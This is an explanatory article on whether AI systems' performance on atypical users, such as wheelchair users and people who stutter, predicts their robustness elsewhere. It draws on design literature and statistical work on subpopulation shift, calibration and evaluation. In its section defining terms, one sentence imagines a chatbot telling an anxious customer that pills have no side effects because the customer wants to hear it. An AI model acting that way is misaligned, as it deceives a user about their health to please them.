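# Does performance on atypical users predict how robust AI systems are in general?

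## The stress-test claim and what it asserts

Designers and disability researchers have long argued that how well a technology works for people with unusual needs shows how well it will handle things its makers did not foresee. In artificial intelligence (AI), the argument concerns systems that learn from examples, such as speech recognisers, image classifiers and the software that steers driverless cars. An atypical user is a person whose speech, images, language, behaviour or needs are rare in the data that developers used to train and test a system. Many atypical users are disabled people, but speakers of minority dialects can also be atypical users.

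Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, applied the argument to machine learning in her talk *We Count*. She was speaking to a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. She called people with lived experience of disability "the stress testers of our systems" and compared them to canaries in a coal mine.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

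Treviranus's main evidence is a story about testing models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, and every model decided to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the more mature models made the same decision "with greater confidence".

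Treviranus's (2018) thesis, *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, gives a fuller account. The vehicles were simulations, and the test input was a three-dimensional capture of the friend approaching an intersection. The friend has cerebral palsy, pushes her chair with her feet and moves rather erratically. Well-meaning pedestrians also misread her, grabbing the chair and pulling her back to the pavement she came from.

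A model's confidence is the probability it attaches to its own prediction, and more data could raise that confidence even when the prediction is wrong. Someone who enters the road backwards is facing the pavement she has just left, so a model that predicts wheelchairs will move the way they face will predict that she is leaving the road. A very simple model might count the wheelchairs moving in each direction, add one imaginary case to each count so that it never reaches certainty (Laplace's rule of succession), and use the resulting share as its probability. After ten wheelchairs, all moving forwards, it gives the next one an 11/12 chance of moving forwards, or about 92%. After a thousand, all moving forwards, it gives 1001/1002, or 99.9%. The extra 990 examples contained nothing about the friend, but they raised the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. Real driving models are far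 more complex, but more data can also make them more confident in a wrong prediction.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Treviranus (2024) argues that the problem goes deeper than missing data, because AI will still favor the statistical average even if disabled people are fully and proportionally represented. The crude learner supports her claim. With ten backward-moving wheelchairs among the thousand, it still gives forward motion a probability of 98.9%, but only because it makes the same prediction for every wheelchair. A model that also takes in the pushing feet, the turned head and the chair's direction a second ago can make a different prediction for the backward-moving user, provided that its training data included people who move like her. Treviranus concedes that explicit training on this scenario would fix "this particular glitch", but she worries about the next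 exception that nobody has thought to include.

The story is thin evidence, and its details vary between tellings. The W3C talk puts the test in 2015. In This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), a podcast episode, Treviranus dates it to 2013 and adds that some developers had oversampled the wheelchair data, giving it more than its natural share. In Treviranus (2017), *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, a magazine article, the friend is a man called Adam, perhaps for privacy. She does not name the models or report their confidence scores. Other people's retellings change the story further. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the American disability-rights group DREDF, the system fails to recognise the friend as a person at all, which is a different fault from misjudging her path and would need a different fix. DREDF rightly labels the story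 "anecdotal evidence". These problems do not make the core of the story hard to believe.

Treviranus draws a conclusion much broader than the story. She told the workshop that systems that value the edge of human variety adapt to change, respond to the unexpected, detect risk and transfer to new contexts. She presents this as a finding, in connection with an early experiment her group calls the "lawnmower of justice". She pictures human needs as a starburst, with about 80% of them crowded into the middle fifth of the space and the rest scattered over the remainder, based on answers she has collected informally since 1979. The lawnmower cuts the top off the bell curve, so that a learning model loses the advantage of serving the crowded middle and has to account for the edges. She doesn't name a task, compare the result with an unmodified model, or report any measurements, including scores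 in a new context.

Treviranus words the claim most boldly in the 2017 article, where she writes that intelligence that stretches to include outliers is "more noise tolerant" and better at handling the unexpected. For support, she cites her own earlier paper on the web and economic inclusion. On the podcast, she mentions economic modelling and long-term evaluations in which services designed for the full range of needs lasted longer and cost less. That may well be right about services, which people patch and extend for years, but it has little bearing on how a trained model behaves in fog.

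### The argument from design

The idea predates current AI. Alan Newell, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee, presented it at the 1993 InterCHI conference on human–computer interaction, as Pullin and Newell recall in *Focussing on Extra-Ordinary Users* (2007). His article of the same year reached British readers again through *Extra-ordinary Interaction* (1997), a themed issue of the professional magazine Interfaces. Newell pictured each person as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each physical or mental characteristic. A person's position changes as they age, fall ill, get drunk or panic, and their surroundings matter as much as their bodies. His extreme example is a soldier on a battlefield who cannot hear for gunfire or see for smoke, stands waist-deep in water, wears a flak jacket that hampers his hands, and is terrified. Though uninjured, the soldier would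 be severely disabled if he had to use standard office equipment.

Newell and Gregor (2000) say in *User Sensitive Inclusive Design* that an ordinary person in an extraordinary environment is in much the same position as an extraordinary person in an ordinary one. Newell gives the example of a Norwegian telephone with a large keypad for people with physical disabilities, which proved invaluable in outdoor kiosks where callers wore thick gloves.

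The telephone example works because people with stiff fingers and people wearing gloves need the same thing from a keypad, and they use the same keypad, so a change made for the first group also reaches the second. Neither condition is guaranteed in a system that learns. Slurred speech and traffic noise both make words harder to recognise, but a speech recogniser may fail on them for unrelated reasons, and a large model can learn to handle one without getting better at the other. How far Newell's comparison applies to AI is therefore an empirical question.

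Newell also argues, without relying on this parallel, that most people tolerate and adapt to bad interfaces, so the effects of poor design become obvious only under fatigue or other extreme conditions. Disabled users often cannot adapt, so the fault is obvious immediately.

Pullin and Newell collect cases in which designs for unusual users led to widely used products. The first cassette recorder was made for blind people, who found reel-to-reel machines hard to use. Predictive typing on mobile phones descends from an input device for people who could press only a few keys. The designer of the OXO Good Grips kitchen tools began with his wife's arthritis. But the list was chosen from products that spread, so it cannot show how often designs for unusual users stay in their niche. The cassette also sounded worse than the reel, and sceptics doubted that anyone with a choice would accept it. Newell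 and Gregor warn that making a product accessible to one group can make it harder for others to use. For example, a textured floor guides blind people but gets in the way of wheelchairs.

A later version of the argument starts from the user's circumstances. Eric Meyer opens the chapter *Incorporate Stress Cases* with the night when a helicopter was taking his daughter to hospital with a mass in her brain. He pulled up the hospital's website on his phone and could find nothing on what to do in an emergency. The chapter comes from Wachter-Boettcher and Meyer's *Design for Real Life* (2016), which proposes the term "stress case" for what designers had dismissed as an "edge case". Superbloom's *What are stress cases?* defines the term as an aspect of a person or a context "pushed to an extreme", which covers both Newell's soldier and Treviranus's friend. The blog essay *Methods of crisis* extends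 the term to blind people who use screen readers, and argues that a design that works in extreme situations is likely to work for the imaginary average person as well.

That inference goes from hard cases to easy ones. Treviranus needs a much more ambitious inference, from some hard cases to different hard cases. The design literature sometimes confuses the two. In *The Outlier in All of Us*, Lam quotes the design firm IDEO as saying that anyone who neglects people at the far reaches won't find answers that work for everyone. This is true almost by definition, since "everyone" includes those people, but it leaves open whether designing for them prepares a system for other kinds of unexpected cases.

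### What "robust" can mean

Suppose a bank trains a speech recogniser on recordings of calls to its branches. Next week's calls to the same branches are in-distribution because they come from the same mix of cases as the training data. Calls from a fishing boat in a gale are out-of-distribution. Data is out-of-distribution if it includes a kind of case that the training data lacked, or if it has a different mix of the same kinds of cases.

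Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs differ from the training data, and the word means little unless someone specifies the difference. For example, a supermarket scale that identifies fruit by camera may still work under new ceiling lights but fail when the shop starts selling dragon fruit, a fruit it wasn't trained on.

Average-case performance is performance over all users in their usual proportions. For example, a telephone menu might understand 98% of what 980 callers say but only 40% of what another 20 callers say, because they stutter. If all the callers speak the same amount, the average is 96.8%. If the menu stops understanding those 20 callers entirely, the average falls to 96.0%, a change that a manager watching the average would hardly notice.

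Alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend, which is separate from how capable it is. A chatbot that can't understand a medicine leaflet lacks a capability, while one that understands the leaflet but tells an anxious customer that the pills have no side effects, because the customer would like to hear it, is misaligned. Treviranus's wheelchair story concerns capability, since nobody suspects that the driving models understood the friend's path and ignored it.

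Atypical users can be either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. On the podcast, Treviranus describes people at the edges as "out of distribution", but some of them are in the training data, just in small numbers. The retested models had training data on wheelchair users who roll forwards, so a district with more such people would change only the proportions, which is known as subpopulation shift. Backward motion seems to have been missing from the data altogether, which would make users who move that way out-of-distribution.

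An atypical user also differs from an adversary and from a corrupted input. An adversary chooses an input because it makes the system fail, like a prankster who tapes over part of a road sign to fool a car's camera, and will look for another trick when the first stops working. Treviranus's friend wants the car to understand her, and she will cross the road the same way tomorrow, so developers can learn her pattern. A corrupted input has lost information on the way in, such as an image of a pedestrian taken through a smeared lens. An image of an unusual wheelchair may be perfectly sharp, but the system lacks experience with that kind of wheelchair. A classifier could handle unfamiliar wheelchairs well and blurred images badly, or the reverse. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) uses 467 wheelchair photographs, collected separately from the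 training data, to measure how classifiers deal with the variety of wheelchairs, and examines the effect of artificial blur in another analysis.

### Three claims in one

"Stress tester" runs together three claims that can be true or false independently.

The detection claim, the most modest, is that testing with atypical users reveals faults that ordinary tests miss. It would be doubtful if developers ran such tests on many systems and found only faults that their ordinary tests had already caught. The wheelchair story supports the claim, because one person exposed a dangerous error in every model she encountered, and the error remained after further training that the developers had expected to fix it.

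Standard test data make it easy to miss a fault of this kind. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) notes that widely used driving datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and Cityscapes do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. A score on these datasets therefore cannot show how well a detector works for people who use such aids. The paper's own dataset fills part of the gap with over 28,000 annotated images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. However, those people are graduate students acting out scenarios in a car park, and a student in a borrowed wheelchair will probably roll it forwards rather than backwards. *DiverSim*, a simulation tool that generates pedestrians with diverse user profiles, revealed potential biases in current detectors. Both kinds of test are useful, but they contain only the variety that their designers thought of, and real atypical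 users also behave in ways the designers did not anticipate.

The prediction claim asserts that systems which score better with atypical users also hold up better under other kinds of change. One could test this by scoring a few dozen speech recognisers on speakers with Parkinson's disease, on ordinary speakers in heavy traffic noise, and on plain in-distribution speech. The first two scores will almost certainly correlate to some degree, because a generally better recogniser tends to do better on everything. The claim fails if that correlation disappears after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The wheelchair story is not evidence either way, because every model failed, so it can't show whether models that do better with atypical users are also more robust elsewhere.

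There is some reason to think the claim could be true. *Outlier bias*, an abstract on AI and the mapping of curb ramps, lists wheelchair riders, people with service animals and people walking with bicycles among those whom such systems have failed to "see". Treviranus's thesis mentions a suggestion that similar design flaws explain why a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking with her bicycle. If all these failures have one cause, such as a rigid model of what a pedestrian looks like, then a system that handles the wheelchair has probably lost that flaw and will handle the bicycle too. It will not if the developers have simply added backward-moving wheelchairs to a list of known exceptions. A contest that Treviranus announced in 2017, a "race to the edge" with secret tests of atypical scenarios, could have supplied half of the data needed to test the claim. Her thesis reprints the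 announcement but gives no results.

The training claim holds that training on data from atypical users makes a system more robust for everyone. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) come close to it in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, which recommends including disabled people in data and testing to create a "more inclusive and robust system". Treviranus is a co-author and the friend in the wheelchair appears there too, so the recommendation is not independent support. A system can also become more inclusive without becoming more robust, if it improves only for the people whose data it received. A fair test would train two copies of a system on equal amounts of data, replacing some of the second copy's ordinary data with data from atypical users, and then compare the copies on other people and in other conditions. The amounts have to match because more data of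 almost any sort tends to help. If the second copy does no better, the claim is wrong for that system and those conditions.

In its simplest form, the training claim is that adding data from a group the system fails will make the system robust. The wheelchair story is evidence against this, because the models became more confident in a fatal mistake about a wheelchair user after the developers added data from wheelchair users. The story doesn't test a more careful version of the claim, in which the new data cover many different ways of moving. The people in the added data were atypical pedestrians but apparently typical wheelchair users. Treviranus said on the podcast that the only data characteristic disabled people share is distance from the average. If so, a label such as "wheelchair user" is a poor guide to how varied a dataset is, and a developer can collect many examples under that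 label without including anyone who moves like her friend.

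## How far errors on a small group limit errors elsewhere

Part of the prediction claim follows from simple arithmetic. If a system makes many errors with atypical users and those users become more common, its overall error will rise. A developer who has measured the group's error can calculate the rise in advance. The same arithmetic shows that a developer can learn little from one group's error about other kinds of change.

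### When the mix of users changes

To get a system's overall error, multiply each group's error by its share of the cases and add up the results. With two groups:

overall error = (typical share × typical error) + (atypical share × atypical error)

Suppose that speech recogniser A gets 5% of typical cases and 40% of atypical cases wrong, while B gets 4% and 60% wrong. If 5% of cases are atypical, A's overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%, and B's is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.8%. A buyer who saw only these totals would think the two equally good. But at a stroke clinic where 30% of cases are atypical, A's error rate would be 15.5% and B's would be 20.8%.

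Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* that the rise in a system's overall error equals the increase in the atypical share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' errors. The atypical share grew by 25 percentage points. The gap is 35 points for A and 56 for B, so A's error rose by 8.75 points and B's by 14. They also prove that, for any number of groups, the overall error can change by at most the share of cases that moved between groups multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group errors. If a system has the same error in every group, changing the mix therefore does not change its overall error.

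A lower error rate on atypical users can make up for a higher one on typical users only if enough cases are atypical. Recogniser B is better for typical users, so it has the lower overall error rate whenever fewer than one case in 21 (4.8%) is atypical. The calculation also covers only the groups included in it. If the atypical users are people who stutter, callers in a gale would be a third group, whose error rate would have to be measured separately.

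This kind of change is called subpopulation shift. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) notes that WILDS, a benchmark of real-world datasets, separates it from domain shift, in which the data come from a new source such as another hospital. The formula relies on an assumption stated in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) that the groups' shares may change, but each group must keep the same kinds of cases, with the same correct answers. The stroke clinic could easily break this assumption. If its patients slur more heavily than the atypical callers on whom the developer measured the 40%, the forecast of 15.5% is too low.

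The gap between groups also depends on how the developer trained the system. Kim, Jo and Chae simulated four groups and tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. When two large groups supplied 90% of the training examples, average accuracy across the four groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst-served group was about 31%. TabPFN predicts by comparing a new case with labelled examples and giving each example a weight. A median of 97% of the weight went to examples from the same group for cases from the large groups, compared with 23% for cases from the small groups. The model therefore based its predictions for rare cases mostly on their similarity to common ones.

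A developer who hasn't measured a small group's error rate separately can infer very little about it from the overall rate. A group can't have more errors than the total, so its error rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of cases. If the overall error rate is 6.75%, a group that makes up 30% of cases has an error rate of at most 22.5%. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, the same calculation gives 135%, so the system could be wrong on every case in that group.

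### The worst-served slice

Developers usually don't know which group will grow. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a measure that doesn't require them to name the groups in advance. The developer chooses some attributes, such as age, region and diagnosis, and estimates the model's expected loss for every combination of them. Loss is a score for how wrong a prediction is, and in the simplest case the average loss is the error rate. The developer also chooses a minimum share, α. The worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, however odd its makeup.

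There are infinitely many such subpopulations, but W_α is easy to calculate. If all cases are ranked from highest expected loss to lowest, the worst-served group of share α is the top α of the ranking. Replacing any of these cases with lower-ranked ones, or adding more cases, would lower the average loss or leave it unchanged. W_α is therefore the average loss over the worst α of the population. People in finance have long used the same quantity, which they call conditional value-at-risk.

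In a subpopulation that makes up a share α of the data, no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common as it is in the data as a whole. Conversely, if a new population is a reweighting of the old one that stays within this limit, its average loss cannot exceed W_α, provided the expected loss for each kind of case stays the same.

In the stroke clinic, atypical cases became six times as common, so the relevant α is one sixth, or 16.7%. The worst-served sixth of recogniser A's original cases contains all the atypical cases, which are 5% of the total, and the rest are typical. This sixth is therefore 30% atypical and 70% typical, and its error is 15.5%, the same as in the clinic. So no reweighting that makes cases at most six times as common can give A an error above 15.5%.

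One can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which W_α stays within it. Li and colleagues call this number, α*, a certificate of robustness, and a smaller α* is better. If a manager will accept an error of 10%, α* is 35% for A and about 47% for B. In this example, A stays within the limit until about 14% of cases are atypical, and B only until about 11%.

The certificate is much stronger than a good score with one atypical group, because it covers every large enough group that the chosen attributes can distinguish. If the attributes include age and region but not stuttering, errors for people who stutter are averaged with those for everyone else of the same age and region. Combinations of attributes also matter. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues found that a model's errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, more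 than across either attribute alone.

The warfarin data also show that the measure does not always change the choice of model. Li and colleagues compared four models on 4,788 patients. Loss in the worst-served 5% was as much as six times the average, but simple linear regression did about as well there as the more complex models. All four had much the same weakness, so choosing a different one would not remove it.

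### A test on satellite images

The satellite experiment comes closer to testing the prediction claim, because Li and colleagues could check their choice of model against later data. The task was to sort satellite images into 62 categories of building and land use. They compared the models on images taken up to 2013, the same period as the training images, and used images from 2016 to 2018 to represent the unknown future.

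Three of the four models started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These were an ordinary DenseNet, a DenseNet trained with IRM (a penalty meant to favour features that work equally well across domains), and DPN-68, which has a different design. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was a blend of two versions of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text.

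| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet with IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

Three of the models had indistinguishable average accuracy on the early images, and DenseNet with IRM was slightly behind them. A developer going by average loss would have picked DenseNet with IRM, which was the least accurate model on the later images. Going by W_α would have meant picking CLIP WiSE-FT, whose lead on that measure grew as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate model on the later images, and its lead was larger in Africa, where every model did worst, but it still got most of the African images wrong.

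This is encouraging, but the tie on the early images was partly artificial. Li and colleagues chose the blend of CLIP versions so that its accuracy would match that of the other models. They also rescaled its confidence, which raised its average loss from 1.6 to 2.78. Without the rescaling, average loss, like W_α, would have favoured CLIP WiSE-FT. Forcing a tie is a fair way to test whether W_α adds information when the averages agree, but it does not show that a developer choosing among the original models would have needed W_α.

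The rescaling may also have helped CLIP WiSE-FT on the worst-case measure. The loss in this experiment is highest for confident mistakes, which make up the worst tail. Making a model less confident lowers its loss on those mistakes, though it raises its loss on the cases it gets right. After the rescaling, CLIP WiSE-FT's average loss was 2.78 on the early images and only 3.08 on the later African ones, against 4.46 to 5.61 for the other models, as one would expect if its predictions had become less confident. Rescaling doesn't change which category a model ranks first, so it can't explain CLIP WiSE-FT's lead in accuracy.

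Another possible bias has the opposite effect, making the reported gap in the worst tail too small. A developer can see the loss on each image but not the expected loss for each kind of image, so Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. This second model underestimated the extreme losses, and did so more for the ImageNet models than for CLIP WiSE-FT, so the true gap was probably wider.

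Two further comparisons gave the same result. In one, a different CLIP blend and a network called ResNet-18 had nearly equal accuracy on the early images (47% and 48%) and the same average loss, but their losses on the worst-served tenth were 3.47 and 5.05. On the later images, the CLIP blend reached 45% and ResNet-18 only 40%. However, every comparison was between CLIP and a network trained on ImageNet. The results may all reflect only that CLIP copes well with unfamiliar images, and W_α could have tracked that difference without being a good predictor in general. Comparing a few dozen models of varied origin would be a better test.

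The guarantee did not strictly apply to the later images. Years had passed, and the African images showed many more residential buildings, so both the mix of cases and their appearance may have changed. W_α was only a forecast here, though it did identify the right model.

### Calibration on many groups

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) sets a different requirement, that a model's average predictions stay correct in populations nobody has sampled yet. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Multicalibration also requires this within each of many overlapping groups. The paper's main theorem needs only a weaker property, that the average prediction roughly matches the average outcome within each group. The MCBoost algorithm repeatedly looks for a group in which the predictions are too high or too low and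 corrects them.

The reason this carries over to new populations is short enough to give in full. Describe the new population as the old one with each kind of person counted w times, where w is above 1 for kinds that have become more common and below 1 for the rest. The average outcome in the new population then equals the average of w × outcome in the old one, and the average prediction equals the average of w × prediction. The error of the estimate is the difference between them:

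error in the new population = average, over the old population, of w × (outcome − prediction)

MCBoost reduces this kind of average. Its "groups" can be weightings of the population, so if w is one of the weightings it covered, the error on the new population is small even without data from it. If w only resembles one of them, the error grows with the mismatch. A predictor has universal adaptability if it does about as well on any new population as propensity scoring, the usual method, which needs a fresh sample and a fresh model of the differences for each one.

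Kim, Kern and colleagues tried this on deaths within 15 years in two large US health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died. The target survey had a younger and whiter sample, of whom 17.6% died. Reusing the source survey's death rate gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Standard propensity scoring was off by 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning model by 1.1, and the model's multicalibrated version by 0.5.

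The results for smaller groups were more uneven. People outside the White, Black and Hispanic categories made up 1.55% of the first survey, or about 310 people. Their true death rate was 9.0%, and the multicalibrated estimate was 2.1 percentage points too low. For people aged 18 to 24, the true rate was 2.2%, and the multicalibrated estimate was 1.8 points too high. The ordinary model's error for that age group was 6 points.

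The choice of groups matters even more when the population changes drastically. In another test, the researchers estimated voter turnout from online interviews and exaggerated the difference between the people interviewed and the target population. They defined the groups with either linear formulas or decision trees, which split people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Errors stayed low with the linear groups. With the tree-based groups, the estimates were good when the population shift also followed a decision tree, but had considerable errors when the shift was smoother.

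The main weakness of this guarantee for atypical users is that it covers only averages. The crude wheelchair counter described earlier, which gives 98.9% for every wheelchair, is almost perfectly calibrated for wheelchair users as a group but wrong about all ten in the thousand who move backwards. It would fail the test only if the list of groups included one such as "people who push with their feet". *HappyMap* (2023) extends the guarantee to individual predictions and their uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) analyses how far multicalibration itself holds in a new population. Both results still depend on how well the chosen class of functions captures the shift between populations.

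### Where the guarantees stop

Reweighting cannot produce a kind of user who was missing from the sample. If all thousand wheelchairs in the sample moved forwards, so do all those in any reweighted version, and neither α* nor multicalibration protects Treviranus's friend. With a single example of backward motion, the guarantee would cover her, but only barely. If backward motion then rose a hundredfold, from one case in a thousand to one in ten, the relevant α would be 1%, and the developer would be relying on the worst ten of the thousand cases.

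The guarantees also fail if the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, software that helps a night-time emergency line decide whom to send might learn that callers with slurred speech are usually drunk. On a line for people recovering from strokes, slurred speech would mean something else. Any low error the developer may have measured for callers with slurred speech would no longer hold, and adjusting the groups' shares would not reveal the problem.

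Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the mix of groups has changed or the relation between input and outcome has. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a statistical test for finding subgroups in which that relation has changed, separately from any change in the mix. In one of its simulations, only the mix changed, and accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. A developer who saw only that fall could not tell whether to collect more examples of the growing groups or to relearn how inputs relate to outcomes.

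Some methods aim to forecast a model's accuracy on a new population from unlabelled data, without testing each group. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they failed under subpopulation shift when the groups involved a strong spurious correlation, meaning a misleading regularity in the data, such as cows nearly always standing on grass. The methods worked again on each category of image separately, which removed the strong correlation. A mistaken rule about atypical users, such as that wheelchairs always move the way they face, is the same kind of regularity, so labelled tests with the people concerned are hard to avoid.

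### What forty people can show

Recogniser A's 40% error rate for atypical users might come from a test in which it failed 16 of 40 people. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 26% to 55%, using the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions. Even if the 5% error rate for typical users is exact, the forecast for the stroke clinic becomes a range of about 11% to 20% instead of a single figure of 15.5%.

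Recogniser B failed for 24 of 40 people, so the same test gives an interval of about 45% to 74% for its failure rate. If a different 40 people tried each recogniser, the 20-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Testing both recognisers on the same 40 people usually gives a more precise comparison, because a person who is hard to understand is hard for both. Narrowing the interval for A to about 5 points either way would take around 370 atypical users. If 5% of a random sample were atypical users, that would mean recruiting about 7,400 people.

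The usual formula for error bars makes small tests look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula assumes that the average result follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only for large samples. If a system fails none of 40 people, the formula gives an error rate of zero with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval reaches nearly 9%. In their simulations with 100 test items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

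They also warn about items that belong together, such as several questions about one passage. The same problem arises in speech tests. If 40 people each record 25 sentences, the developer has 1,000 recordings but only 40 speakers, and an error bar that treats the recordings as independent will be much too narrow.

Comparing many small groups also tends to exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose a system has a true error of 40% in each of ten groups, and a developer tests 40 people from each. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 24 points between the best and worst groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average for this reason, and give a correction. On a real dataset of incomes, the differences between groups were significant by the usual measures but not by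 the corrected one. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem, because the lowest score is often partly due to chance. Li and colleagues face it too, since their limits on the error in W_α grow in proportion to 1/α.

According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend either to drop small groups or to merge them into a category such as "other". Dropping them leaves people who are already marginalised out of the analysis, as Lum and colleagues point out, although it makes the statistics tidier. Merging them is also a problem, because a speech recogniser may fail people who stutter and people with a rare accent for unrelated reasons, and the merged score describes neither group. The 2024 paper instead fits one regression to all the groups, so that the estimate for a small group also uses data from groups that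 share some of its attributes. It reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) developed estimators for small groups, but the confidence intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too wide to be useful. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), this population often makes up less than 1% of a sample, and in groups that small, sampling error probably outweighs the other bias the paper studied.

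A larger sample does not correct for an unrepresentative selection of people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that scores for each group can be invalid when the people tested do not represent their group, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how they were selected. Forty people recruited through a speech clinic may stutter more severely than most people who stutter, or may have had more practice speaking to machines. The interval of 26% to 55% does not account for either possibility.

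## Whether a good score on one unusual test predicts a good score on another

A system's error rates for different groups of users can be used to estimate how its overall error rate will change as atypical users become more common. The prediction claim is stronger. If it is true, a speech recogniser that makes fewer errors with people who stutter, for example, will also make fewer errors in strong wind. A raw correlation between the two scores would be weak evidence for this, because better systems tend to do better on nearly every test.

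### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration. Other researchers had rebuilt the test sets of popular image benchmarks and found that models scored lower on the new versions, but that the new scores followed the old ones almost perfectly. To see how far this pattern extends, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy.

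For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, in-distribution accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. For 162 models trained on satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy, even though that was measured on images taken several years later, in the region of the world where the model did worst. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, and rarely off it.

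The points form a straight line only after a transformation called the probit, which replaces each accuracy with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line must appear in a simple case. Inputs from two categories form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and each model separates them with a flat boundary. A model's transformed accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. The shift multiplies the centres' positions by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. Afterwards:

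new transformed accuracy = (α/γ) × old transformed accuracy + effect of the push on this model

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so the last term is close to zero and all the models lie near one line. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The prediction claim depends on that small last term. It can be true only if stuttering and gales shift the inputs in at least partly related directions. If the directions are unrelated, a recogniser whose boundary happens to suit people who stutter has no advantage in a gale beyond its general accuracy.

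A model's effective robustness is how far it sits above the line:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − the accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy

The term comes from earlier work by Taori and colleagues. In the satellite experiment, for example, CLIP WiSE-FT was three points more accurate on later images than two models that had matched it on the early ones. If every model sat exactly on the line for every shift, the most accurate model on ordinary data would also be the most robust. Testing with atypical users would still show how badly the model serves them, but it would not help predict how the model performs in gales.

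### Removing what the scores share

Suppose a developer tests four speech recognisers on ordinary speech, on atypical users and under another shift, such as traffic noise. The table gives the percentage of sentences each transcribes correctly. The expected scores come from the best-fitting straight lines, which happen to be the in-distribution score minus 20 and minus 30.

| Recogniser | In-distribution | Atypical users | Expected | Difference | Other shift | Expected | Difference |
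|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 42 | 40 | +2 | 29 | 30 | −1 |
| D | 70 | 48 | 50 | −2 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| E | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| F | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |

The scores with atypical users and the scores under the other shift have a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two columns of differences, which statisticians call residuals. Multiplying the residuals in each row and adding the results gives −2 − 6 + 6 + 2 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. Once the developer knows a recogniser's in-distribution score, also knowing its score with atypical users does not improve a straight-line forecast of its score under the other shift.

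The raw correlation is still useful, because a buyer who had only the scores with atypical users would correctly rank the four recognisers by how well they handle traffic noise. But a much cheaper test on ordinary speech would have given the same ranking.

The residuals for atypical users are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which suggests that the true relation is a curve. If the scores in traffic noise followed the same curve, their residuals would have the same pattern and the partial correlation would be 1, even though no recogniser had any special strength. Researchers can guard against this by using the probit or by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

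### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues report several exceptions themselves. The most dramatic is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Among models that were right about 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

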